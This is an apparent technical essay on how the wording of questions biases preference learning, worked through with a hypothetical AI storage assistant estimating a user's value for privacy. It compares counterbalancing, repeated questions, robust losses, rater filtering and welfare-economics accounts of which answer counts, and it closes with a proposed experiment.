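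| How the wording affects answers | Shift with active selection | Shift with random questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same pull at every price | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Adds the same pull, but only within 2 dollars of θ | $1.00 | $0.74 |
| Makes the user ignore the price 20% of the time | $0.51 | $1.40 |

The experiment would need about 36 people per selection rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the last row. This assumes that each person answers 25 questions in each wording and that the size of the shift varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 dollar. Detecting the smaller difference in the second row would take about 420 people per rule.

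## Ways to reduce the effect of phrasing

A designer can change how the assistant words its questions, which questions it asks, whom it asks or how it learns from the answers. Several of these changes reduce random error but not the shift caused by wording.

### Using opposed wordings equally often

Counterbalancing means asking half the questions in a wording that favours one option and half in a wording that favours the other. Suppose b is +1 for "dropping privacy saves 9 dollars" and −1 for "privacy adds 9 dollars". With β at 1, a user whose θ is 9 chooses the private plan 73% of the time in the first wording and 27% in the second. The average is 50%, so the assistant correctly infers that the user is indifferent at 9 dollars.

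The price of this correction is that each answer carries less information. For a yes-or-no answer, the information about θ is:

information = (slope of the acceptance curve)² / (p(1 − p))

At 9 dollars, a neutral wording has a slope of 0.25 and p is 0.5, so each answer gives 0.25 units. Each of the opposed wordings has a slope of 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197 at that price. If the assistant doesn't record which wording it used, it sees the pooled 50%, and each answer gives 0.197²/0.25 = 0.155 units. The assistant then needs 62% more questions than it would with the neutral wording.

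If the system records the wording and includes b in its model, p is 0.73 or 0.27 and each answer gives 0.197 units of information, so the increase in the number of answers needed drops to 27%. If it uses both wordings equally often, it doesn't have to know b in advance, because the errors in estimating b and θ don't affect each other.

The assistant can avoid nearly all of the remaining loss by asking about a different price in each wording. The user is undecided at 10 dollars in the first wording and at 8 dollars in the second. Questions at those two prices give the full 0.25 units each, and the prices average 9 dollars. The only drawback is that the assistant needs a few more questions to find both prices instead of one.

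| How the assistant asks | Information per answer | Questions needed to be within 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral wording | 0.25 units | 61 |
| Both wordings, not recorded | 0.155 units | 99 |
| Both wordings, recorded and modelled | 0.197 units | 78 |
| Both wordings, recorded, with a separate price for each | 0.25 units | 61 and a few more |

All of this assumes that the two pulls are equal and opposite. If they are +1 and 0, the assistant will settle on 9.50 dollars. In general, the estimate is off by the average of the two pulls divided by β. The assistant can't detect this error from the answers.

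The wordings also have to be balanced among the questions the assistant actually asks. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* shows that a judge's biases can cancel out over an ordinary set of comparisons but not over an actively selected one. The same could happen with wording. A designer might write 100 questions, half in each wording, and the assistant might pick ten, seven of them in the first wording. If the assistant ignores the wording, its estimate will be about 45 cents too high. Choosing the price first and then tossing a coin for the wording prevents any lasting imbalance.

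Researchers already counterbalance the order of options. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between two states of the world, varied which came first and pooled the answers into a probability for each choice. Using opposed wordings inside an active loop has less support, mainly from calculations like the ones above.

### Choosing the price and the wording together

An assistant that treats b as unknown can also choose which wording to use next. The assistant from earlier that expected b to be zero, with a standard deviation of 1, still had a standard error of 1.02 dollars after 100 answers in one wording, and another answer in that wording would hardly change this. If the assistant can assume that a second wording has the opposite pull, a single answer in that wording at 10 dollars would cut the standard error to about 0.81. If it had divided the 100 answers evenly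 between the two wordings, asking each near its own switching point, the standard error would be about 0.20. A system that scores questions by how much it would learn about θ would therefore change wording without needing a special rule.

The gain is smaller if the designer can't assume opposite pulls. Suppose each wording has its own unrelated pull, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 dollar. Even with unlimited answers, two wordings would leave a standard error of 0.71 dollars, and ten would leave 0.32. Adding wordings reduces this error as adding answers reduces random error, but only if the pulls centre on zero. Ten wordings that all mention the cost first would share a bias that averaging wouldn't remove.

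*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) comes close to this kind of joint selection. Its system estimates what share of customers would choose each product, and picks the next survey question from a wide variety of formats by expected information gain. According to the paper, this takes a lot of computation because the system has to repeat the calculation for every candidate question and every possible answer. A thousand comparisons with five wordings each would make 5,000 candidates.

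Joint selection also needs a fixed list of wordings. Each phrasing has its own b, and if a language model phrases every question afresh, the assistant never sees any one phrasing often enough to learn its b. The list must also exclude leading questions. Choosing a wording because it makes people fit the learner's model, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, changes the answers but doesn't cancel the shift.

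### Repeating questions

Asking some questions twice gives the assistant an estimate of random error, which it needs for β. If someone errs at a rate f, two answers to the same question will differ with probability d = 2f(1 − f), so:

f = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

Answers that differ 18% of the time imply an error rate of 10%.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their earlier answers. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to judge one person's consistency, but so few repeats give only a very rough estimate. If a person's true rate of changing answers is 18%, the rate observed over 20 repeats could easily be anywhere between about 1% and 35%.

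Repetition can also help a system recover from mistakes. The system in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) counts how many answers would be wrong if each candidate set of preferences were the true one. It keeps every candidate whose count is within two of the lowest, and stops asking when all of them lead to the same recommendation. One wrong answer therefore can't permanently rule out the true set of preferences.

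They tested this on simulated users who chose among 1,000 options with four criteria and answered wrongly 10% of the time. The mistake-counting method asked 22 questions on average and found the best option in all 100 runs. A method that treated every answer as certain stopped after about 8 questions but was right in only 34 runs. A Bayesian method needed 18 questions and was right in 99 runs, but took 3.7 seconds per question instead of 0.04. When the error rate was 25%, the mistake-counting method's accuracy fell to 88%.

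The method works because each question on which a wrong candidate and the true one disagree adds, on average, 1 − 2ρ more mistakes to the wrong candidate, where ρ is the error rate. This requires errors to be independent and ρ to be below 50%. Wording can break both conditions. At $9.50, a user whose θ is 9 should refuse the private plan, but a wording with a b of 1 makes them accept it 62% of the time. If the assistant asked that question 100 times, the true value of 9 would have about 24 more mistakes than the false value of 10.

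Repeating a question in different words shows how much the wording affects a person's answers. At 9 dollars, with pulls of +1 and −1, this user contradicts themselves 39% of the time when both questions use the same wording and 61% of the time when the wordings are opposed. The 39% comes from random error alone, and the additional 22 percentage points come from the wording. The "About Equal" option gives undecided people another answer, but it can't separate random error from the effect of wording.

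### Asking which feature mattered

A system can also ask people why they chose an option. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) did this for an autonomous car whose driving style depended on seven features, such as speed and distance from other cars. After showing a person two ways of driving and asking which was better, the system asked which feature was most responsible for the difference. It used both answers to update its estimate of how much weight the person gave each feature.

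In simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions, the extra question made the learned weights more accurate. It helped even when simulated users erred as often as a few real people had in a pilot study. In a later laboratory study, people preferred the car that had learned from both kinds of answers and reported a better experience training it.

People in the pilot study also chose more consistently when they had to name a feature. Their estimated β was 5.65, compared with 1.6 for comparisons alone. Someone who gets a choice right 80% of the time with a β of 1.6 would get it right over 99% of the time with a β of 5.65. Participants believed that thinking about reasons helped, and it may have, but the system also picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

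Higher consistency (β) could also reduce the wording error, which is b/β. If b stayed the same, the rise in β from 1.6 to 5.65 would cut that error by about 70%. Nobody in the study varied the wording, so b might also have changed.

The reasons people give can repeat a framing effect, however. Suppose a user must choose between a plan with more privacy, worth 9 dollars to them, and a plan with a 3-point lower risk of losing files, worth 6 dollars. If the words "chance of losing your files" double the weight of the risk, the lower risk will seem worth 12 dollars. The user will choose the safer plan and honestly name the risk as the reason. The assistant then has two answers that support the inflated weight, so it will be more confident in the error than if it had asked only for the choice.

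Each feature question takes extra time, and some have no clear answer. The learned weights improved when simulated users could say "I don't know" if the features mattered about equally. But when the rule for choosing questions also tried to predict these answers and avoid such questions, performance fell to about the level of comparisons alone. The paper's rule used volume removal, so an information-gain rule might work better.

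### Learning only what will change behaviour

Expected information gain treats every detail of a person's utility as worth learning. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead choose questions according to what the system will do with the result. The designer supplies a measure of how similarly two utilities would lead the system to behave, for instance whether they rank the available options alike. The score is then:

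score = expected similarity in behaviour between two plausible utilities, after the answer

Information gain is the special case in which the measure is the probability of the utility itself.

Suppose the private plan is only sold for an extra 5 or 12 dollars. Any θ between those prices leads to the same purchases, so once the assistant is sure that θ is in that range, it has nothing left to learn. If θ is 9, a wording error of 1 dollar does no harm. If θ is 11.50, an upward error of the same size makes the assistant buy at 12 dollars when it shouldn't. The questions it asks to find out whether θ is above 12 will also be close to 12, where this user is nearly undecided and the wording has a strong effect. Selecting for behaviour makes fewer wording errors matter, but it doesn't remove the shift from the answers.

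Ellis and colleagues tested their method in three settings where the system learned in one domain and acted in another. The first used artificial data with 15 features. In the second, a simulated robot with one type of arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, then had to do it with a different arm. In the third, the system learned views about good writing from comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health and applied them to a philosophy forum. The method beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. All the people were simulated, and about 95% of their answers were correct, so the tests don't show how well the method works when errors are frequent or when wording affects answers.

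*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops the idea further in a system that learns from demonstrations. It uses one selection rule for learning the utility and another for producing good behaviour, and proves a limit on how far the resulting behaviour can fall short. In small grid worlds, each rule did at least as well as earlier methods at its own goal.

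*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared information gain with two other rules for choosing questions, entropy and disagreement between plausible reward models. Information gain was the only rule with which all five learning methods did at least as well as they did with random questions. This supports using information gain as a default, but it isn't evidence against Ellis and colleagues' method, which was not among the rules compared.

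### Choosing whom to ask

When many people can answer, the system can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask, as in the methods Liu and colleagues describe. Such methods usually favour people who answer consistently, and their higher β also makes the wording error b/β smaller.

However, consistent answers don't reliably show that a person resists the effects of phrasing, because leading questions also produce consistent answers. Designers can't pick resistant people by their background either. Experts were no less affected than other people in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, and personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in Ghafouri and colleagues' data.

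Choosing people because their answers are more informative can also change whose preferences the system learns. Suppose half of a company's users have a θ of 12 dollars and a β of 2, while the other half have a θ of 6 dollars and a β of 0.5. Near their own points of indifference, people in the first half provide 16 times as much information per answer as people in the second. An estimate that weighted everyone by information would be about 11.65 dollars, although the average θ is 9 dollars.

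*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats this as a question of how to divide a limited budget for human feedback. It contrasts its approach with recent active methods that use feedback more efficiently but don't account for which groups benefit. This remedy is for companies that pool answers from many users, since an assistant with one user doesn't have to divide the budget between groups.

### Noise-robust training losses

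A loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise. Noise-robust losses leave the questions and answers alone and change only how a system learns from them. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that each label has the same chance ε (epsilon) of being reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its corrected loss as:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded answer − ε × loss for the opposite answer] / (1 − 2ε)

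Averaged over random reversals, the corrected loss equals the loss the system would have had with correct labels. The designer has to know ε, the share of labels that are reversed, which the guide puts at 5 to 20% for most real data. The correction also amplifies random variation more as ε rises, and at 50% it is undefined because its denominator is zero.

The correction does nothing about a shift in one direction. Suppose the assistant asks a user with a θ of 9 about 9 dollars 100 times, in a wording with a b of 1. The user accepts 73 times and refuses 27 times. With ε at 10%, the loss treats these as:

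acceptances = (0.9 × 73 − 0.1 × 27) / 0.8 ≈ 79

refusals = (0.9 × 27 − 0.1 × 73) / 0.8 ≈ 21

Without the wording effect, the split would be 50 to 50, so the correction has moved the answers further from the truth. At 10 dollars, the user accepts 50 times out of 100, and the correction leaves the counts at 50 and 50, so the assistant still concludes that the user is indifferent at that amount, whatever value of ε the designer picks.

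Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, allow for errors that are more common in one direction. They use losses for which the penalty for an answer and the penalty for its opposite add up to a constant, so the designer doesn't need to know the error rate. They also show that if errors depend on whether the better response comes first or second, randomly swapping the positions makes them equally common in both directions. For example, if the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators err only on the other 20%, where they are wrong half the time, swapping gives a 10% error rate in both directions.

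Their guarantee assumes that people choose the better option more than half the time, and that both error rates are below 50%. Their example annotator, who always prefers GPT-4's responses to an older model's regardless of quality, would violate the second condition. In the storage example, the assistant's estimate depends on the prices between 9 and 10 dollars. The first condition fails at all of these prices, because most answers favour the private plan although the user would rather have the standard one.

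*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) does not assume that labels are reversed at random. Its method limits the damage an attacker can do by reversing a fixed number of labels, using losses that reduce the training data's influence. A framing effect could count as such an attack, but it would be a large one, because at 9 dollars it changes the equivalent of 23 answers in 100. The proofs cover only models in which the logarithm of a response's probability is built linearly from features.

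### Removing inconsistent raters

Removing people whose answers look unreliable can reduce random error if it catches those who answer carelessly. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well it catches them on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the careless raters, or "spammers". In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged the safety of 350 items. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their work.

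The researchers compared three common reliability scores. One estimates each person's chance of giving the true answer, and the other two measure agreement with other raters. On the crowdworker survey, no score classified people more accurately than leaving everyone in. On the safety data, two of the scores helped slightly, mostly when the researchers removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4% of raters. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels away from those of the genuine raters.

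The scores failed because they are based on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the spammers' answers were indistinguishable from those of genuine raters, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A person who always picks the most popular answer agrees with others more often than a careful person with an unusual opinion does. This evidence comes from only two datasets, but of the 22 the researchers examined, no others kept both the spammers' answers and enough raters per question.

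A filter can change whose views count. Suppose 70 users value privacy at 12 dollars and 30 value it at 6, and everyone answers consistently and without mistakes. At a price of 8 dollars, the 30 disagree with the majority. A filter based on agreement removes them and raises the average value of privacy from 10.20 to 12 dollars.

Filtering out users who contradict themselves has a different bias. If β is 1 and the assistant asks about 8 dollars twice, users with a θ of 8 contradict themselves half the time, and users with a θ of 12 only about 4% of the time. The filter would remove people with moderate views as unreliable. Dropping people or questions because answers change with the wording has a similar effect, since wording mostly changes answers on close calls.

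*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers collect labels, criticizes agreement statistics because a project can raise its score by removing people who disagree, so a high score may reflect who was removed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) keeps people who disagree and groups raters who tend to agree with each other, so that a system can learn several perspectives. This protects minority views, but if everyone read the same wording, that wording will still affect each group's answers.

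### Models with rater and wording terms

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better models could absorb all these problems. Instead of discarding answers or assuming one error rate, a developer could give each person and each wording their own terms. For the storage example, such a model might be:

P(user j chooses the private plan) = σ(βⱼ(θⱼ − c) + bⱼ,w)

Here j is the person and w the wording, so the value of privacy and the effect of the wording can both differ between people. This model can represent the true pattern of answers in the storage example, and with suitable data it would correct for the difference between wordings.

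*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for language models that separates what a person intends from outside factors that reverse the recorded answer. The method lets the chance of a reversal vary from one comparison to the next, and learns this chance from features of the comparison. It could learn how wording affects reversals only if the wording varied and was one of those features, and most published comparisons don't record the wording.

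A developer would have to record each rater's identity and the exact wording they saw, and collect answers to the same content in at least two wordings. Repeating some questions in the same words would help separate the effect of wording from random error. Estimating one user's b with a standard error of 0.20 takes about 100 well-placed answers, the same as for θ, but the same answers can be used for both. With fewer answers per person, the model has to assume that people resemble each other. The average pull of the wordings can't be estimated from data alone, however much there is, so the model also needs an assumption about it, such as that two wordings pull equally in opposite directions.

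Ghafouri and colleagues suggest writing two versions of 10 to 15% of the items and giving each version to different people, which requires no additional ratings. They estimate that 1,000 pairs of versions would take 2 to 4 hours of skilled work. That is at most about 14 seconds per pair. This seems too little, given that they count "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent even though they note that the two words may bring different things to mind.

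Models that describe people's reactions more fully can need new kinds of questions as well as more data. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) uses a later version of prospect theory, with separate functions for gains and losses. The standard questioning scheme for simpler utility models doesn't work for this version, so its method needs two types of question to learn the shapes of the functions and a third to learn how losses compare with gains.

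Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models exist, but reply that some answers don't reflect any preference. Someone who has never thought about privacy might accept 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other, whether the price is 5 dollars or 12. A model with separate terms can detect this if the questions use both wordings and several prices, because its estimate of β will be close to zero and its uncertainty about θ will be very large. A developer who asked at only one price, or reported the average of the two wordings as this user's θ, would record a preference that the user doesn't have.

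## Which answer counts when phrasings disagree

Averaging two wordings can also mislead when the user does have a view about privacy. Suppose the user switches plans at 8 dollars when the assistant writes "privacy adds" and at 10 dollars when it writes "dropping privacy saves". With β at 1, each switching point equals θ plus the pull b of that wording. The assistant can measure both points as precisely as it likes, but it then has two equations and three unknowns, so many combinations fit:

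| θ | b for "privacy adds" | b for "dropping privacy saves" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 dollars | 0 | 2 |
| 9 dollars | −1 | 1 |
| 10 dollars | −2 | 0 |
| 12 dollars | −4 | −2 |

For each wording, every row predicts the same answers at every price. The answers show that the wordings are 2 dollars apart, but not which one is unbiased, or whether either is. A third wording would not settle this, because it would add an unknown along with the extra equation. Counterbalancing gives 9 dollars only because the designer assumes that the two wordings pull answers equally far in opposite directions.

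*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates the problem with a 1990 experiment on coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various amounts of money. Others were given a mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. The gap seems irrational, but the answers don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Even the middle is ambiguous, since the arithmetic mean is $5.12 and the geometric mean is $4.71.

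Sometimes an outside standard settles which answer counts. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity have made a mistake, because everyone prefers a lower bill for the same product. Nobody has a similar standard for how much someone else should value privacy.

### A stable preference behind the answers

Many behavioural economists assume that people have stable preferences and that wording distorts how they express them. This view can explain why the user's answers to the two wordings agree closely at most prices. Under both, the user nearly always takes the private plan at 4 dollars and refuses it at 14. The view also suits cases where one person must decide for another. Infante and colleagues describe a 2001 method for a doctor who must choose an unconscious patient's treatment using only the patient's inconsistent survey answers.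 The method fits a version of prospect theory to the answers, then removes the extra weight on losses and the distortion of probabilities.

A theory like this supplies the assumption that is missing from the answers. Suppose the user gives losses λ (lambda) times their normal weight. "Privacy adds" presents the money as a loss, so the user switches at θ/λ. "Dropping privacy saves" presents privacy as the loss, so the user switches at λθ. Switching points of 8 and 10 dollars then imply that λ is about 1.12 and θ about 8.94 dollars. For the mugs, the same theory supports using the lower figure, $3.12, because choosers compare two gains and only sellers face a loss.

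However, correcting for the extra weight people give to losses is right only if that weight is a mistake. If losing privacy would upset the user more than gaining it would please them, the correction removes part of what they value.

Some evidence suggests that experience removes inconsistencies. Economists tried many times to eliminate the reversals between choosing and pricing bets, including by raising payoffs and clarifying instructions, but the reversals persisted. They disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Participants may have discovered what they wanted all along, or learned to follow a consistent rule because inconsistency cost them money.

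### Preferences built while answering

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews these experiments and argues that people often construct their preferences while answering. On this view, the storage user works out an answer from the considerations the question brings to mind, rather than reporting a price for privacy they already had.

One of Slovic's examples shows how much the method of asking can matter. People considered two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When they had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their numbers, only 4% would have picked that programme. Slovic's explanation is that the most important feature counts for more in a choice, partly because it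 provides an easy justification. The storage assistant asks only for choices, so if privacy is what matters most to the user, the assistant may learn a higher value for privacy than it would by asking the user to fill in a price.

Slovic also warns against assuming that choices are the true preferences. Nearly two-thirds of the reversals in one experiment came from "overpricing", in which people priced the long-shot bet above an amount of cash they would choose over it. The name describes only the direction of the gap, so the error could be in the choice.

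If people construct their preferences, a designer can try to help them do it well. Slovic endorses the idea that people who design such surveys should help respondents build a defensible value rather than try to uncover an existing one. The storage assistant could show both wordings together, explain what each plan protects, and ask the user to settle on a price and give a reason. But a designer who helps someone form a preference can also steer them. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who sees the same difficulty for doctors seeking informed consent and offers no simple rule for avoiding it.

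Slovic applies this view to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices. It is less convincing as an account of a user who has paid for private storage for years and knows what it is worth to them.

### Accepting only rankings that no wording reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set aside the question of what lies behind a choice. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that the person evaluating it treats as irrelevant. Wording can be one of these. Their rule is roughly:

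x is better than y for someone if, under every condition, they never choose y when x is available.

If people choose x under some conditions and y under others, the rule does not rank x and y. Taken literally, it would rank none of the plans in the storage example, because a user who follows the logistic model occasionally picks each plan at any price. One way to adapt the rule is to count, for each wording, only the plan the user picks more than half the time.

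| Extra price | "Privacy adds" | "Dropping privacy saves" | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 dollars | Private | Private | Private |
| 8 to 10 dollars | Standard | Private | Undecided |
| Above 10 dollars | Standard | Standard | Standard |

If a plan counts as chosen whenever the user picks it at least 10% of the time, the undecided range grows to between $5.80 and $12.20.

Under the more-than-half version, an assistant that had learned from only one wording would have to ask before buying the private plan at $9.50, even if it was confident about the purchase. It should show both wordings when it asks, because the answer to either one alone is predictable.

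Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never ranks options in a circle, however erratic the choices. They also prove that it ranks more pairs than any other rule that never overrules a choice. Another rule can rank x above y without overruling the person only if the person never chooses y when x is available, and in that case Bernheim and Rangel's rule also ranks x above y.

The rule's weakness is that an extra wording can widen the undecided range but never narrow it. If a leading question moved the switching point to 13 dollars, the range would run from 8 to 13. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an evaluator to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people, but they acknowledge that choices alone can't always show which to exclude. In a 2016 paper, Bernheim proposed treating a choice as a mistake if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with the information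 the person had, and if they would otherwise have chosen differently. This test would cover a user who takes "8 dollars a month" for a single payment, but not one who feels the loss of privacy more keenly in one wording.

### Whether there is an inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object to the idea that everyone has an inner rational agent, whose consistent preferences would show if psychology didn't interfere. In their example, Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner might still find that his reasons don't settle whether cake is better than fruit, and he could then take whichever was at the front without breaking any principle of sound reasoning.

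If they are right, better reasoning wouldn't necessarily lead the storage user to a single price. SuperReasoner could pick one arbitrarily to stay consistent, but that price would be no evidence of what Joe wants.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting people's preferences on grounds of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. It argues that this defense doesn't require an inner agent. But consistency alone doesn't determine the price, since a user who always switched at 8 dollars would be as consistent as one who always switched at 10.

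Infante and colleagues also argue that Bernheim and Rangel's rule is unhelpful until someone removes the suspect choices. Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) defends the rule against a later version of this criticism. She argues that people have real desires about features such as privacy and cost, but these can be too imprecise to rank every pair of options. If choices agree across conditions, the desires are precise enough to rank the options, but if they conflict, each choice may be a reasonable way of weighing the same desires. The range from 8 to 10 dollars would then describe the user's values accurately, and a single figure of 9 would be falsely precise. Thoma acknowledges that correcting people's mistakes about how to get what they want is still a form of paternalism.

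Sugden still defends the criticism and prefers to judge policies by the opportunities they give people. A storage assistant built on his approach would keep both plans available and let the user choose. Bernheim (2021) replies in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* that Sugden's approach has its own limitations. The approach would also give little guidance to an assistant whose user has asked it to decide.

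### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response and recommend a different treatment for each. The storage examples below apply their scheme.

| Kind of response | Storage example | Recommended handling | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | The user has no view and picks a plan to get past the question | Exclude it or give it less weight | Admit that it has no estimate |
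| Constructed preference | The user works out an answer from what the wording brings to mind | Improve the questions and interpret with caution | Act only at prices where the wordings agree |
| Measurement artefact | The user reads a monthly price as a single payment | Fix the question or screen the people | Discard the answer and ask again |
| Genuine preference | The user has a view that survives rewording | Use it for training | Act on the estimate |

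Sorting real answers this way is difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases in which someone gave an identical chatbot response very different scores. They attributed 25 to the person having no attitude, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to artefacts and 1 to a genuine but unsettled preference. They report that all the inconsistent scores for generic content, such as greetings, came from people with no attitude. But they had used the response's content to tell missing attitudes from constructed preferences, so this result largely follows from their definitions.

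Consistency can't fully separate the four kinds either. A user with no view might always choose the cheaper plan to finish quickly, and so look like someone who firmly places no value on privacy. A user who takes "privacy" to mean protection from hackers would also answer both wordings consistently, but would be valuing something the plan doesn't provide.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such misunderstandings by interviewing people about how they read a question. They also suggest differential item functioning, a statistical method that checks whether groups with similar overall views answer a particular question differently. The storage assistant could replace the doubtful word by asking about a plan that "keeps your files on your device".

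### Testing a learned preference

A developer can't check the assistant's estimate against the true θ, but can test whether it survives rewording.

A developer who repeats questions in the same words to measure random error should compare the agreement between answers with the rate the model predicts, not with 100%. With β at 1, the model predicts only 61% agreement at a price one dollar from the switching point.

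The developer can measure agreement across wordings by estimating a separate switching point for each. Active selection makes these estimates more precise, which leads to overconfidence when the assistant uses only one wording but makes a disagreement between two wordings easier to detect. With 25 answers per wording, a standard 95% test would detect the 2-dollar gap in a single user about 94% of the time if the assistant selected the prices, and about 42% of the time if it drew them at random.

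Another test is to train the assistant on one wording and have it predict answers to the other. If the assistant learns from "privacy adds", it will predict that the user switches at 8 dollars. The table shows how often this prediction is right when the question uses "dropping privacy saves", compared with a prediction learned from that wording.

| Test prices | Learned from the same wording | Learned from the other wording |
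|---|---|---|
| Random, from 0 to 16 dollars | 91% | 86% |
| Random, from 8 to 10 dollars | 72% | 28% |

Most of the questions are easy, so a developer who looks at accuracy over the full range could easily miss the drop. On close calls, the assistant does much worse than a coin toss. Developers should therefore report accuracy on close calls separately.

The last test is whether the disagreement changes the final decision. In the earlier example of a plan sold only at 5 or 12 dollars extra, the disagreement between 8 and 10 dollars doesn't affect the decision. If the plan costs 9 dollars extra, the decision depends on the wording. For a chatbot, developers could train a separate reward model on the answers to each wording and count how often the two models pick different responses.

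An estimate can pass all these tests and still be wrong if both wordings share a bias or an ambiguous word. At least one test wording should therefore avoid the terms used in training.

### Crossing selection with wording

The experiment outlined earlier would measure how much rewording shifts the estimate in two groups, one with selected prices and one with random prices. Adding test questions and repeats would show how well each method predicts answers and how noisy those answers are.

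As before, everyone would answer 25 learning questions in each wording. The system would start a fresh estimate for the second wording, so the first set of answers couldn't affect the second set of questions.

Each set would also include ten test questions with the same prices for everybody, and people would answer five of these twice. The system wouldn't learn from these answers. Both groups need the same test questions because selected questions are closer calls, so people would contradict themselves more often on them even if selection had no effect on how carefully they answered. The total is 80 questions, or 20 minutes at 15 seconds each.

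People might remember the first wording when they answer the second, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants seemed to do. Researchers should therefore also compare the two wordings using only each person's first set of answers. This comparison needs more participants because different people answer each wording.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Wording shifts both groups equally, and selected questions lead to better predictions in both wordings | Using selection and dealing with wording separately |
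| Wording shifts the estimate more with selected questions | The view that selection makes wording effects worse |
| Wording shifts the estimate less with selected questions | The view that selection gives some protection from wording effects |
| Selected and random questions lead to equally good predictions | Using random questions, which are simpler |
| People who got selected questions contradict themselves more on the repeated test questions | The view that hard questions make people answer less carefully |

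Selected questions might improve predictions in the wording the system learned from but not in the other wording. A developer might then still use selection, but would have less reason to if they couldn't control the wording in later use.

The researchers could end by showing each person both wordings side by side and asking for a single price, then asking again a week later. If people gave much the same price whichever wording they had seen first, that would fit a stable preference, but it would also fit a preference that people construct in a reliable way. If the price depended on which wording came first, that would favour Slovic's view. If many people said they couldn't name one price, Thoma's account of imprecise desires would explain why.
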